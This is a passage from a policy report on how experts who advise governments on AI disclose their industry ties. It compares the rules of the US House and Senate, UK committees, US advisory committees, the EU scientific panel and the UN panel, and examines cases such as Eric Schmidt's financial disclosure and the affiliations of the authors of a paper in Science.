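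The EU gives industry a separate place on an Advisory Forum. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), the forum has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society and gives the Commission broader advice.

Anderljung, one of the 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel, was among the 15 guests the Tech Transparency Project had counted as having ties. The classifications differ because the Commission asks about employers and contracts, while the Project also followed money through organisations.

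The United States has gone in the opposite direction. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the White House on all of science, and AI is at the top of the current administration's research priorities. In March 2026 President Trump named its first 13 members, and Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Almost all the others are current or former chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, also co-founded a quantum-computing company, Qolab.

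Earlier councils had far more academics. By Taylor's count, 8 of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term were university scientists. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* gives 7 of 13, excluding the chair, which is nearly the same share. Under President Biden, the share was 19 of 28, or 68%. Members from industry used to be mostly heads of research or chief technology officers, much like the scientists who hold joint posts, but are now mostly company owners and managers. The order that re-established the council allows up to 24 members, so the balance could still shift.

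The number of dual affiliations can therefore be low for opposite reasons. The EU panel has few because its rules exclude people with current jobs at AI providers, while the American council has few because it has hardly any professors left.

Some of the same people also advise several bodies. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, belongs to the EU panel, testified to the Senate and led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*. Dally, the Nvidia scientist at the Senate hearings, was also on the Biden-era PCAST. Adding up the seats on different bodies would count such people two or three times, and percentages can understate the effect that one well-connected adviser has on the advice governments receive.

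National AI councils are the least documented group, and nobody seems to have compared their membership across countries. The UN biographies include a few examples. Neznamov, the Sberbank manager, chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Barral, of Google DeepMind, was a member of the French government's commission on generative AI. The clearest case of dual affiliation is Matsuo, who has chaired Japan's AI Strategy Conference since 2023 while also being a professor at the University of Tokyo and a director of SoftBank.

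## What must a witness or panel member disclose, and to whom?

Whether the public can find out about a tie such as Matsuo's SoftBank directorship depends on what experts must declare and who can read their declarations. An expert can disclose everything to an ethics official or a university dean without the public learning of it. The rules vary widely between institutions. The EU bars members of its scientific panel from working for AI providers, while the US Senate has no disclosure rule for its witnesses.

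### The House of Representatives

Clause 2(g)(5) of US House Rule XI, commonly called Truth in Testimony, is a detailed disclosure rule for witnesses who appear in a non-governmental capacity. The House adopted it in 1997 after a campaign by conservatives who wanted to identify witnesses who depended on federal money, according to The New Republic (2021). At first it covered only federal grants and contracts. That history probably explains why the rule is still much more thorough about public money than private money.

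In 2015 the House added money from foreign governments to what witnesses must disclose. The *New York Times* had reported the year before that foreign governments and officials had given at least $92 million to 28 American think tanks over four years.

The House made its latest major addition to its witness disclosure rules in January 2021, at the proposal of Katie Porter, a Democrat from California. Shaw (2021), in *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole*, described the kind of case it was meant to cover. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, had urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to keep investing in NATO, but her disclosure form left out her seat on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor for a NATO agency. The old rule covered only the organisations a witness represented, so witnesses could avoid it by saying they were testifying in a personal capacity.

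Since 2021 witnesses have also had to disclose whether they are a fiduciary of any organisation with an interest in the subject of the hearing. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act for another's benefit. The rule's examples are a director, officer, adviser or resident agent (a person who receives legal papers for a company). The current text, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets it out, requires three things of a non-governmental witness:

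- a curriculum vitae;
- any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and that the witness, or an organisation the witness represents, received in the past 36 months, with the amount and the source;
- whether the witness is a fiduciary of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee must put these disclosures online 24 hours before the witness appears if it can, and no later than a day afterwards. It may black out details to protect the witness's privacy or security.

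A November 2021 resolution would have replaced the fiduciary question with a narrower one about organisations that had taken money from certain foreign entities, according to a LegiList summary (2021). The House did not adopt the resolution, and the fiduciary question was still in the rule in July 2025.

Individual committees can require more than the standard rule does. The Foreign Affairs Committee requires witnesses to disclose foreign government money that they are still negotiating, and the Natural Resources Committee requires them to disclose litigation involving the federal government. The Armed Services Committee went furthest. From 2018 its form covered payments from any organisation, "whether public or private", with a material interest in the subject, and it still did when The New Republic examined the forms in 2021. One of its subcommittees handles Defense Department policy on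 AI, according to committee rules published by the U.S. House of Representatives. A professor testifying about military AI could therefore have been asked about company money, while one testifying about chatbots under the standard rule would not have been.

Some committees have asked for less than the rule requires. The Investigative Reporting Workshop found that at least 1,354 of the forms witnesses submitted from 2015 to 2018, or nearly 17%, had no question about foreign funding.

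Enforcement is weak, too. The forms that The New Republic examined carried a warning that intentionally withholding a conflict is a federal crime. But the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* that it found no penalty under the House's own rule beyond the threat of criticism on the House floor. A breach also poses little risk to a bill, because only members of the committee that held the hearing can object to the bill on those grounds, and only if they objected in time at the committee stage.

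### What a professor with shares would write

Suppose a computer science professor owns 3% of an AI start-up, and a House committee calls the professor to testify about a bill that would regulate the start-up. The professor testifies "as an individual" because the university did not send them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* makes witnesses tick either "Self" or "Organization". Witnesses commonly choose "Self". The New Republic looked at 70 witnesses from think tanks that had taken foreign funding, who testified in the first eight months of 2021, and found that only 14 had testified for their organisations. Academics have a good reason to choose "Self", because professors do not normally speak for their universities. Michael Boskin, a Stanford economist, told the magazine that this custom derives from academic freedom.

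A witness who ticks "Self" leaves both the university's and the start-up's grants off the form. Before 2021, this choice could determine almost everything a witness had to disclose. A spokesman for the House Rules Committee told POGO that experts did not have to disclose their organisation's funding if the invitation had asked them to testify as individuals. Witnesses must now answer the fiduciary question in either capacity.

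The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles much of the legislation on technology. A completed copy of its witness form, Ramzanali's *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2025), shows how little a professor would have to disclose. Asad Ramzanali, a director of AI and technology policy, filled it in for a June 2025 hearing. Ramzanali wrote "self" as the entity represented and "N/A" under grants, and attached the required CV. None of the form's seven items covers shares, salary, consulting fees or research money from companies. The fiduciary question requires only a tick for yes or no, so a witness who ticks "yes" does not have to name the organisation.

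| The professor's interest | What the standard form requires from someone testifying as an individual |
|---|---|
| 3% of the start-up, with no role in it | Nothing |
| A seat on its board or scientific advisory board | A tick for "yes", without the company's name, the fee or the value of any shares |
| A research job at an AI company | Unclear |
| A company grant to the professor's laboratory | Nothing |
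| A federal grant to the professor for AI research | The amount and source |
| The start-up's contract with the Pentagon | Nothing, unless the professor is representing the start-up |
| Fees from a foreign company | Nothing, unless the money comes from a foreign government |

It is unclear whether the research job makes someone a fiduciary, because the rule's examples include an adviser but not an employee. The list is open-ended, so a lawyer could argue that employees also count because they owe their employer a duty of loyalty. But many think tanks told The New Republic that they did not consider their fellows fiduciaries. If companies and universities read the word the same way, a professor who advises a company two days a year has to tick "yes", but one who works there four days a week can tick "no".

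The issue in the last row of the table came up publicly in 2019, when Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's personal lawyer, testified to the House. A Republican member accused Cohen of leaving foreign contracts off the form, including one with the Swiss drug maker Novartis. Cohen replied that the contracts were with companies, not governments, and a Democratic member confirmed that the question covered only governments. Under that reading, a professor could leave out fees from Samsung or Alibaba.

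The CV fills some of these gaps, because many professors list company jobs and consultancies on it. But the rule doesn't specify what a CV must contain, and CVs almost never list shares. A professor could therefore report the exact amount of a small federal grant, omit shares worth millions, and still comply with the rule.

Witnesses can volunteer more than the rules require. Boskin, testifying in a personal capacity about pandemic relief, disclosed his board seats at Oracle and Bloom Energy, though he described the interests as minor and indirect. "I always err on the side of caution," he told The New Republic.

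### The Senate and the UK Parliament

The Senate has no equivalent of Truth in Testimony, as POGO and The New Republic pointed out. Each committee sets its own requirements, and the Judiciary Committee's matter most here because one of its subcommittees held the "Oversight of AI" hearings. The *U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary Rules of Procedure* (2025) require witnesses to submit a written statement and a CV, normally at least 24 hours before the hearing. Witnesses do not have to declare any interests, so the professor with the start-up would not even have to tick a fiduciary box to testify there.

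Senators may still know more than the public about a witness's company ties. Committee staff often interview prospective witnesses before inviting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), and could ask about those ties then. Any senator can also ask during the hearing, which puts the answer on the record, but in either case someone has to think to ask.

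UK select committees, the groups of MPs or peers that investigate a subject and publish reports on it, have no standard disclosure form for witnesses like the US House's. Committees often ask people who give oral evidence to state any relevant interests, particularly in the House of Lords, and the answers appear in the published transcript. Specialist advisers have a clearer duty to disclose. They are outside experts, many of them professors, whom committees appoint to help with an inquiry, which can include drafting questions. They declare their interests to the committee, which normally publishes the declarations in its minutes.

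### US advisory committees

Outside experts who join an American advisory committee usually fall into one of two legal categories, and the category determines whether they must disclose their finances.

Special government employees are outside experts whom an agency appoints for no more than 130 days' work a year. The agency wants their own judgment, so most federal ethics rules apply to them. Representative members speak for an interest group, such as chip makers, trade unions or consumers, and nobody expects them to be impartial. The law does not treat them as government employees, so they file no federal financial report and the conflict statute does not cover them. The public may know whom a representative speaks for, but it does not learn what shares the person owns, and neither does the agency unless it asks.

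An agency could plausibly appoint a professor who also works for a company as either a representative of the AI industry or a special government employee. Representatives openly speak for the industry and are exempt from the ethics rules, while special government employees are expected to be neutral and must disclose their interests and sometimes recuse themselves. Agencies are not supposed to choose representative status merely to avoid the ethics rules, but the choice is theirs.

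Most special government employees on advisory committees file a financial report that federal law keeps confidential, using either Form 450 from the Office of Government Ethics or an agency's own version. They list assets, sources of income, debts, outside positions and any agreement about a future job. The standard form does not require the value of each asset, so an ethics official can see that a member owns shares in a start-up but not what they are worth. The few members who work more than 60 days a year at a senior rate of pay must file a public report instead.

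Ethics officials use the report to apply the federal conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. The statute makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee, including a special government employee, to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their financial interests. Giving advice counts as participating. The interests of certain other people and organisations count as the employee's own:

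- a spouse, minor child or general partner;
- an organisation where the person is an employee, officer, director or trustee;
- a prospective employer with whom the person is negotiating or has an arrangement.

The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation. The statute does not apply to congressional witnesses, who are not executive-branch employees.

How much the statute restricts an expert depends on what counts as a "particular matter". Suppose the professor with 3% of a start-up becomes a special government employee on an AI committee. The professor must stay out of any review of a bid from the start-up. The same applies to a review of draft safety rules for AI developers, because rules aimed at a specific industry are also a particular matter and these would affect the value of the shares. The agency can grant a waiver in either case. The statute doesn't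 apply if the committee discusses whether the United States should spend more on AI research in general, because a broad question of policy is not a particular matter.

One exemption in the regulations lets members of advisory committees discuss rules for a whole industry when their only interest is a salary from a company in it, as long as the rules would not affect their employer in some special way. It does not cover shares in the employer. Another exemption covers small holdings of publicly traded shares, so it would not help the owner of a private start-up.

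For the professor, the law is stricter about shares than about a salary, whereas the House form omits shares. The statute is also weakest on national AI strategy, where much of the work consists of broad recommendations, though a member's advice could still affect the value of their investments.

### Eric Schmidt's 38 pages

Advisers can disclose their finances to the government without the public seeing them, as happened at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise it and the president on AI, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. On joining, Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of the other commissioners, according to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022). Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington. In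 response to a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records, the government withheld Schmidt's entire disclosure.

Schmidt had therefore disclosed a great deal to the government, but the public received none of the 38 pages. Other sources revealed some of his investments. Winters lists stakes in Abacus.AI, in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military, and in Sandbox AQ, which spun off from Google's parent. But an outsider's list cannot show whether the official form was complete, or whether ethics officials asked Schmidt to sell anything or stay out of any discussion.

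The commission also refused at first to open its meetings and records, although the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to hold open meetings. EPIC sued, and a court ordered the commission to open both. The public could then follow what the commissioners said but still could not compare it with what the chair owned.

The case for confidentiality is that people with complicated finances might refuse to serve if anyone could read their financial reports, and some might fill them in less frankly. That case is weaker for a chair than for an ordinary member, and weaker still when the body makes recommendations about public money. The commission called for a large increase in federal spending on AI research and use, and Winters argues that Google, Oracle and Amazon, whose executives sat on it, stood to profit. The conflict statute probably does not cover policy as broad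 as spending on a whole field of technology, and Winters does not accuse Schmidt of breaking a disclosure rule.

Schmidt is an investor, not a professor, so his case does not involve a dual affiliation. But a professor's confidential report would be just as hard for the public to see.

### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel for the EU's AI Act advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, particularly on enforcing the law (European Commission, *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). Article 10 of the panel's rules, *Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, adopted in March 2025), bars members from current jobs and contracts with AI providers "which could affect their independence" and requires them to declare other interests. The Commission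 will publish the declarations, and members serve renewable two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

The ban on contracts applies only to those "which could affect their independence". Without that phrase, it would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. A strict reading could also exclude the staff of a university that releases a language model under its own name, because the AI Act's definition of a provider is broad enough to include the university. The phrase avoids both results, but it leaves the Commission to decide which contracts matter.

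For the professor with 3% of a start-up that sells AI systems in Europe, the rule would probably work like this:

- Shares with no role in the company are neither a job nor a service contract, so the professor could join the panel but would have to declare them publicly.
- A paid consultancy or seat on the board would almost certainly rule the professor out until it ended.
- A company grant to the professor's laboratory is usually a contract between the company and the university, so it would more likely belong in the declaration.
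- A past job at an AI company would not bar the professor, but any shares left over from it would need declaring.

European citizens could thus learn about shares that an American witness need not mention and that an American committee member reports only in confidence.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, wanted a stricter approach. In September 2024, six months before the Commission adopted the regulation, ICCL's Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan sent the Commission a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). The AI Act required the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. Shrishak and Ryan argued that this would be impossible, because AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency,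 who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

Their legal argument is the strongest part of the letter. The panel helps decide which AI models pose systemic risks and may examine companies' documents. A company could challenge a decision in court by arguing that the experts were not impartial. The letter cited *D&A Pharma*, a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled for a drug company that had objected to an expert's ties. A court can therefore overturn an enforcement body's decision because of an expert's conflict of interest, even if the conflict did not change the expert's advice.

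Shrishak and Ryan also predicted that the Commission would easily find impartial experts, since it and the member states already fund the best academics. Any expert with a conflict could join the Advisory Forum instead. The Commission filled all 60 seats while excluding current employees of AI providers, which partly supports their prediction. But it did not exclude people with past jobs, shares or company grants. Excluding them too would have shrunk the pool, but not drastically, since most European faculty with usable records in the study by Abdalla and colleagues had no industry funding.

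The regulation meets the ICCL's demand where current jobs are concerned and relies on disclosure for nearly everything else. Public declarations help only if members fill them in fully and the Commission checks them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has a different kind of panel, which advises the chair, Yoshua Bengio, on the content. Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN can each nominate one member, who also promotes the findings at home. Members represent the bodies that nominated them, so they are more like the representative members of an American committee than like the EU's independent experts.

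Governments can nominate people from companies, and at least two did. The official July 2025 list for the *International AI Safety Report* names 31 members, with two seats still empty. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group, and Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo, the managing director of the company LobsterTel. Most of the others are officials or work at public research bodies.

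The list gives each member's country, name and post, with no declaration of interests. Kitano's post is enough disclosure, since readers can see that Sony has a stake in AI. The format works less well for the professors and institute directors, whose titles don't show whether they have consultancies, shares or company grants. Members only advise the chair, which limits the damage an undisclosed interest could do, but the report is meant to inform many governments, whose officials would benefit from knowing about such interests.

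The UN panel has a conflict-of-interest rule of its own.

### What universities collect

Universities often know more about a professor's outside work than the government bodies the professor advises. Harvard Medical School, which is fairly strict, requires faculty to use an internal website to report every outside job, paid or unpaid, including many honorary and visiting posts at other universities. They also list the job on relevant grant applications, along with any money, equipment or staff it gives them.

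American universities also collect financial information because research funders require it. Under the rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, investigators must tell their university about payments above $5,000 from a company related to their work, and about any shares in a private one. Such a rule would cover the professor's 3% stake. The university then decides whether the interest conflicts with the funded research.

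Few of these reports become public, for several reasons:

- Universities collect them to protect research and enforce limits on outside work, not to inform legislators.
- The reports contain personal financial information and sometimes companies' confidential plans, and professors might be less frank if they expected publication.
- Universities gain money and jobs for their graduates from company ties, so they have little incentive to draw attention to them.
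- In most cases no law requires publication.

Funders' rules may also make it easier for a journalist to find out about a cancer researcher's conflict than an AI researcher's. The Public Health Service requires universities to give the public information about senior researchers' conflicts, on a website or on request. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the computer science done at American universities, also requires disclosure to the university but does not require universities to inform the public. State public-records laws sometimes help journalists find out about professors' conflicts at public universities such as Berkeley, but they generally do not cover private ones such as Stanford and MIT.

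Even if a university published all its conflict-of-interest records, they would not settle whether a professor has a conflict as an adviser. The university reviews whether outside interests might distort the professor's research or teaching. It could reasonably conclude that shares in a chatbot company do not affect a project on computer vision. It does not have to consider whether the same shares matter when the professor testifies about chatbots.

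### Who declares what

| Person | What they declare | Who receives it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House witness | CV, related federal and foreign-government money, and whether they are a fiduciary | The committee | Yes, online, with redactions |
| US Senate witness (Judiciary Committee) | CV only | The committee | There is no declaration of interests to publish |
| UK select committee witness | Relevant interests, if the committee asks | The committee | Yes, when stated in public evidence |
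| UK specialist adviser | Relevant interests | The committee | Normally, in the minutes |
| US special government employee | Assets, sources of income, debts and outside posts | The agency's ethics officials | Usually not |
| US representative member | The group they speak for | The agency | The group is; there is no federal financial report |
| EU scientific panel member | Any interest that may compromise independence | The European Commission | Yes, under the rules |
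| *International AI Safety Report* advisory panel member | Country and post appear on the official list | Readers of the list | Country and post only |
| Professor at an American university | Outside jobs and, for much federally funded research, financial interests | The university and sometimes the funder | Rarely |

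## How complete are the disclosures made in practice?

Experts also advise policymakers through their publications, without filling in a committee's disclosure form. Journals have rules about competing interests, but authors can list whatever affiliations they like on a website. One group of AI researchers has published much the same argument in a journal and on a website, and readers of the two versions learned very different things about whom the authors worked for.

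### One argument, published twice

In a 2024 web article, "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy", 17 researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules against it. Politicians were making the same argument, including Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that year and said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

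The web article listed only its authors' university posts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the 17 authors also had roles at for-profit companies. Joelle Pineau was then vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies that future AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the article's authors added a note to say that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies.

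Anyone who searched for the five names would have found Pineau's job and the start-ups, so Casper and colleagues went too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden". But a busy legislative aide would have seen just a list of universities, and even the October note revealed only that there were ties to look up.

*Science* published the second version in July 2025, by which time it had 20 authors. A paragraph in its acknowledgements lists outside roles. The table compares the for-profit roles in that paragraph with those that Casper and colleagues had found.

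| Author | Role found by Casper and colleagues | Role printed in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-founder, World Labs | "At" World Labs |
| Percy Liang | Co-founder, Together AI | "At" Together AI and three other companies; adviser to two more |
| Ion Stoica | Co-founder, Databricks and Anyscale | Executive chairman of both |
| Joelle Pineau | Vice-president of AI research, Meta | None |
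| Gaël Varoquaux | Co-founder, :probabl. | None |
| Sanjeev Arora | None | Part-time employee, Meta |
| Yejin Choi | None | Consultant, Nvidia |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | None | Board member, Inflection AI |
| Sanmi Koyejo | None | Co-founder, Virtue AI |
| Dawn Song | None | Founder, Oasis Labs; "at" Virtue AI |

Eight of the 20 authors (40%) have a for-profit role in the printed list. Two others, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, report seats on the boards of research and advocacy groups. Nelson also lists a board seat at Mozilla, a non-profit foundation that owns companies, and counting it would bring the total to nine. Seven of the eight have a dual affiliation in the strict sense. The eighth, Cuéllar, works mainly at a think tank, the Carnegie Endowment, and is a visiting scholar at Stanford.

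Pineau's and Varoquaux's company roles appear in the earlier list but not in the later one. Pineau left Meta at the end of May 2025, two months before the *Science* version came out, and so had no current job there to report. The journal printed nothing about :probabl. and Varoquaux. That role may have ended, or Varoquaux may have told the editors about it without the journal printing it. The missing entries in the acknowledgements therefore don't show that either of them broke a rule.

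A printed list of disclosures can be narrow. *Science* asks authors about ties over the previous five years, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, whose audit of social media research appears below. A job that ended two months earlier would ordinarily fall within that period. Yet the only past role printed is Choi's consultancy for Ai2, a non-profit laboratory. Readers cannot see what else the authors told the editors.

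The *Science* list includes five people whom Casper and colleagues had not named. The list gives no dates, so their roles may have begun after the web article was published, or Casper and colleagues may have missed them. Either way, asking the authors is more reliable than an outsider's search.

The journal version's disclosure is much more complete than the web version's, most likely because the journal asked for it. The journal article also cites Casper and colleagues' paper, but does not link that paper's criticism to the longer disclosure. Even the longer disclosure omits shares, pay and hours, and it describes Li and Liang only as "at" companies they co-founded. The authors also recommend that outside testers of AI models state publicly whether the developer pays them, though they left out much the same information about themselves in 2024.

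### The UN panel's unpublished declarations

The UN scientific panel's disclosure rule looks demanding. Members must disclose "all financial, professional, or personal interests" that could create a conflict of interest, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. This wording is broad enough to cover both Yutaka Matsuo's directorship at SoftBank and philanthropic ties. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentary on expert appointments, writes that officials assessed the declarations before nomination and agreed on steps such as recusal where necessary.

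The public has seen none of these declarations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) omits them, although it has sections on the panel, its donors and its secretariat. Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, criticised the omission within days of publication. They also noted that the report names its four donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts, conditions or the split between cash and in-kind support.

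Tucker and colleagues were careful about what this proves. They wrote that it was not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity. Their complaint is that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust. They compared it with three other international scientific bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of each expert's disclosure form.
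- The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

The UN's best defence for keeping its AI panel members' forms private is that the IPCC, a widely respected panel, does the same. But the IPCC's rules are public, and confidential forms are easier to defend when outsiders can read the procedure for checking them. The IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy in plenary, as Oweke explains, whereas the resolution that created the AI panel did not set out how its rules of procedure would be made. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The UN's public account leaves open who reviews the members' declarations, what counts as a serious conflict, and whether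 anyone has ever stepped out of a discussion.

The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and presented their report in July, so they may yet publish more. Tucker and colleagues want declarations for every member, and a standing committee with rules on recusal.

Their own article discloses two connections to the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the five authors, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that their site had received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is among the panel's donors. These disclosures let readers take both connections into account, as the authors want readers of the panel's report to be able to do.

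Published information has already let one government challenge a member. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, Ukraine abstained and warned of a potential conflict of interest over Russia's nominee, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Ukrainian representative said this person helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The description fits Andrei Neznamov, whose UN biography lists a post at Sberbank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object, but other delegations could check the claim about the bank.

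Philanthropic ties are harder to see because they rarely appear in a list of employers. After Ahmed reported in September 2026 on the panel's links to donors behind OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline in Byline Times, a British news outlet. The UN was acknowledging a risk to the members' judgment, not a fault in their advice. Without published declarations, the public depends on journalists to find such ties and on the UN's assurance that officials have dealt with them.

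### The Alignment Project

A British research fund raises a related question about Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), pays for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Each project can receive up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government at first described the fund as a consortium that would distribute up to £15 million. According to Kahl, by February 2026 it had grown to £27 million from public, industry and philanthropic partners and supported 60 projects.

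In July 2025 the institute named Bengio to the project's expert advisory board, whose members "guide the direction and research focus" of the work. Bengio also leads one of the 60 projects, which is at LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Both facts were public, and the government described LawZero as Bengio's organisation when it announced the project. LawZero is not a company, so this is not an industry tie, but it raises the same questions about declaring interests and stepping aside.

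In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government about the board's part in funding decisions, board members' declared interests and any recusals in the first round, and the size of LawZero's award. According to Kahl's summary of the answer, LawZero will receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, the grant goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally, and the board's members take no part in choosing which projects receive money or how much.

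That separation removes the most obvious worry, that board members could vote money to their own projects. LawZero's grant is also not unusually large, at well below the £1 million limit. It is above average, since the average would be £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects.

The government did not answer the part of the question about declarations and recusals. Members may have declared everything and stepped aside whenever they should have, but the public cannot confirm this. The government could have given such details. It gave a Commons committee the recusal terms in September 2026, when the chair of another research funder took a job at Anthropic (McDonald, 2026).

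The separation also covers only the last stage of the process. A board that guides a programme's research focus could influence which subjects the programme invites proposals on, and an adviser's field might benefit without any adviser seeing an application. Kahl points out that the institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board. The board therefore had no part in designing that call unless officials consulted its members beforehand. The government has not said whether they did. Research funders often face this problem in small fields, where the people best able to advise are also among the most likely applicants.

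Disclosure was similarly limited in an earlier case. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio also founded. Mila was to employ researchers and writers for the *International AI Safety Report* because they had to answer to its chair, Bengio. Officials prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, as British procurement law requires. When asked in the House of Lords whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed.

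Kahl says these are questions about institutions, not allegations against Bengio. Each body checks its own decision: procurement officials look at a contract, a grant panel at applications, and an appointments process at a candidate's suitability. A person's roles might still affect one another in ways that none of these checks covers. Kahl wants each institution to consider an adviser's other roles where they bear on its own work, and does not want a global supervisor of experts. This is a modest request, but an institution can meet it only if its declaration form covers those roles.

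### An audit of social media research

Three cases cannot show how often disclosures fall short, and nobody seems to have audited disclosures in AI policy advice. Bak-Coleman and colleagues came closest with their study of social media research, discussed earlier as a test of public records. They compared the ties they could find with those the papers disclosed.

They searched company announcements of grants and fellowships, as well as a database of scientific publications, for ties between each author of the 295 articles and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties could be funding, employment or joint work with company staff. They confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand from a second source. A tie counted only if it fell within the journal's period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The table shows how many articles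 had a tie that a reader could have found in each place.

| Where the tie appears | Share of the 295 articles | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A company employee among the listed authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| A statement of competing interests | 13% | 10–17% |
| Anywhere in the article, including the funding notes | 20% | 15–25% |
| Anywhere in the article or the public data | 49% | 43–55% |

Only about two in five of the articles with a tie revealed one anywhere in the text. Authors declared "no competing interests" in 227 of the articles, but 42% of those had a tie within the journal's disclosure period. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time. Authors with ten years of company support were only slightly more likely to report a tie in a given paper than authors with one year.

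Some authors who disclosed nothing probably thought they had nothing to report. The study counts co-writing a paper with a Meta employee as a tie, and such collaborations were the most common kind. It also counts Microsoft funding when the article is about X. An author might honestly regard neither as a competing interest, so not every missing disclosure in the table breaches a journal's rules. But this explains only some of the omissions. The mix of employment, funding and collaboration was similar in articles that disclosed a tie and those that did not, so authors were not just leaving out old collaborations while reporting all their grants.

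Public data probably undercount industry ties more than they overcount them. They do not cover shares, board seats, consulting fees or unrestricted gifts, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

Some of the articles' editors and reviewers also had ties. Of 80 academics who edited 167 of the articles, 34% had a tie, and they handled 35% of those articles within the journal's disclosure period for their ties. Among 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, about 30% had a recent tie. None of these ties appeared in the published articles. But editors and reviewers normally declare interests to the journal, not to readers, so some may have reported theirs privately.

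Bak-Coleman and colleagues use these figures to estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This is their least certain number, because they assume that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the few who gave their names. They also write that 194 of the 295 articles (two-thirds) had a known tie through an author or editor. This looks wrong, because the two-thirds rate seems to apply only to articles with an academic editor. A rough recalculation from their other figures gives about 173. Adding the likely reviewer ties still gives about 80%, so the error doesn't seem to affect their estimate.

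By November 2025, 745 policy documents had cited the articles. Articles with company ties received on average roughly twice as much attention as the others, counting policy documents, news coverage and academic citations. The researchers cannot say whether that is due to better data, company publicity or the authors' prominence.

The percentages should not be applied directly to AI, because the sample is small and comes from a few prestigious journals, while much AI research appears at conferences with their own rules. But the conditions are similar, since social media researchers depend on platforms for data much as AI researchers depend on developers for models and computing power. An official who reads "no competing interests" under an AI policy article should probably treat it as weak evidence of independence.

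Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors state which ties they do not have, such as funding, collaboration or employment, instead of using that stock phrase. Their own declaration is unusually detailed, listing a $50,000 Meta grant on which one of them was named but unpaid, a paid talk at Amazon, Microsoft's support for their research centre, and accommodation at two conferences that Google and Meta paid for.

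## What does medicine show about whether industry ties shift advice?

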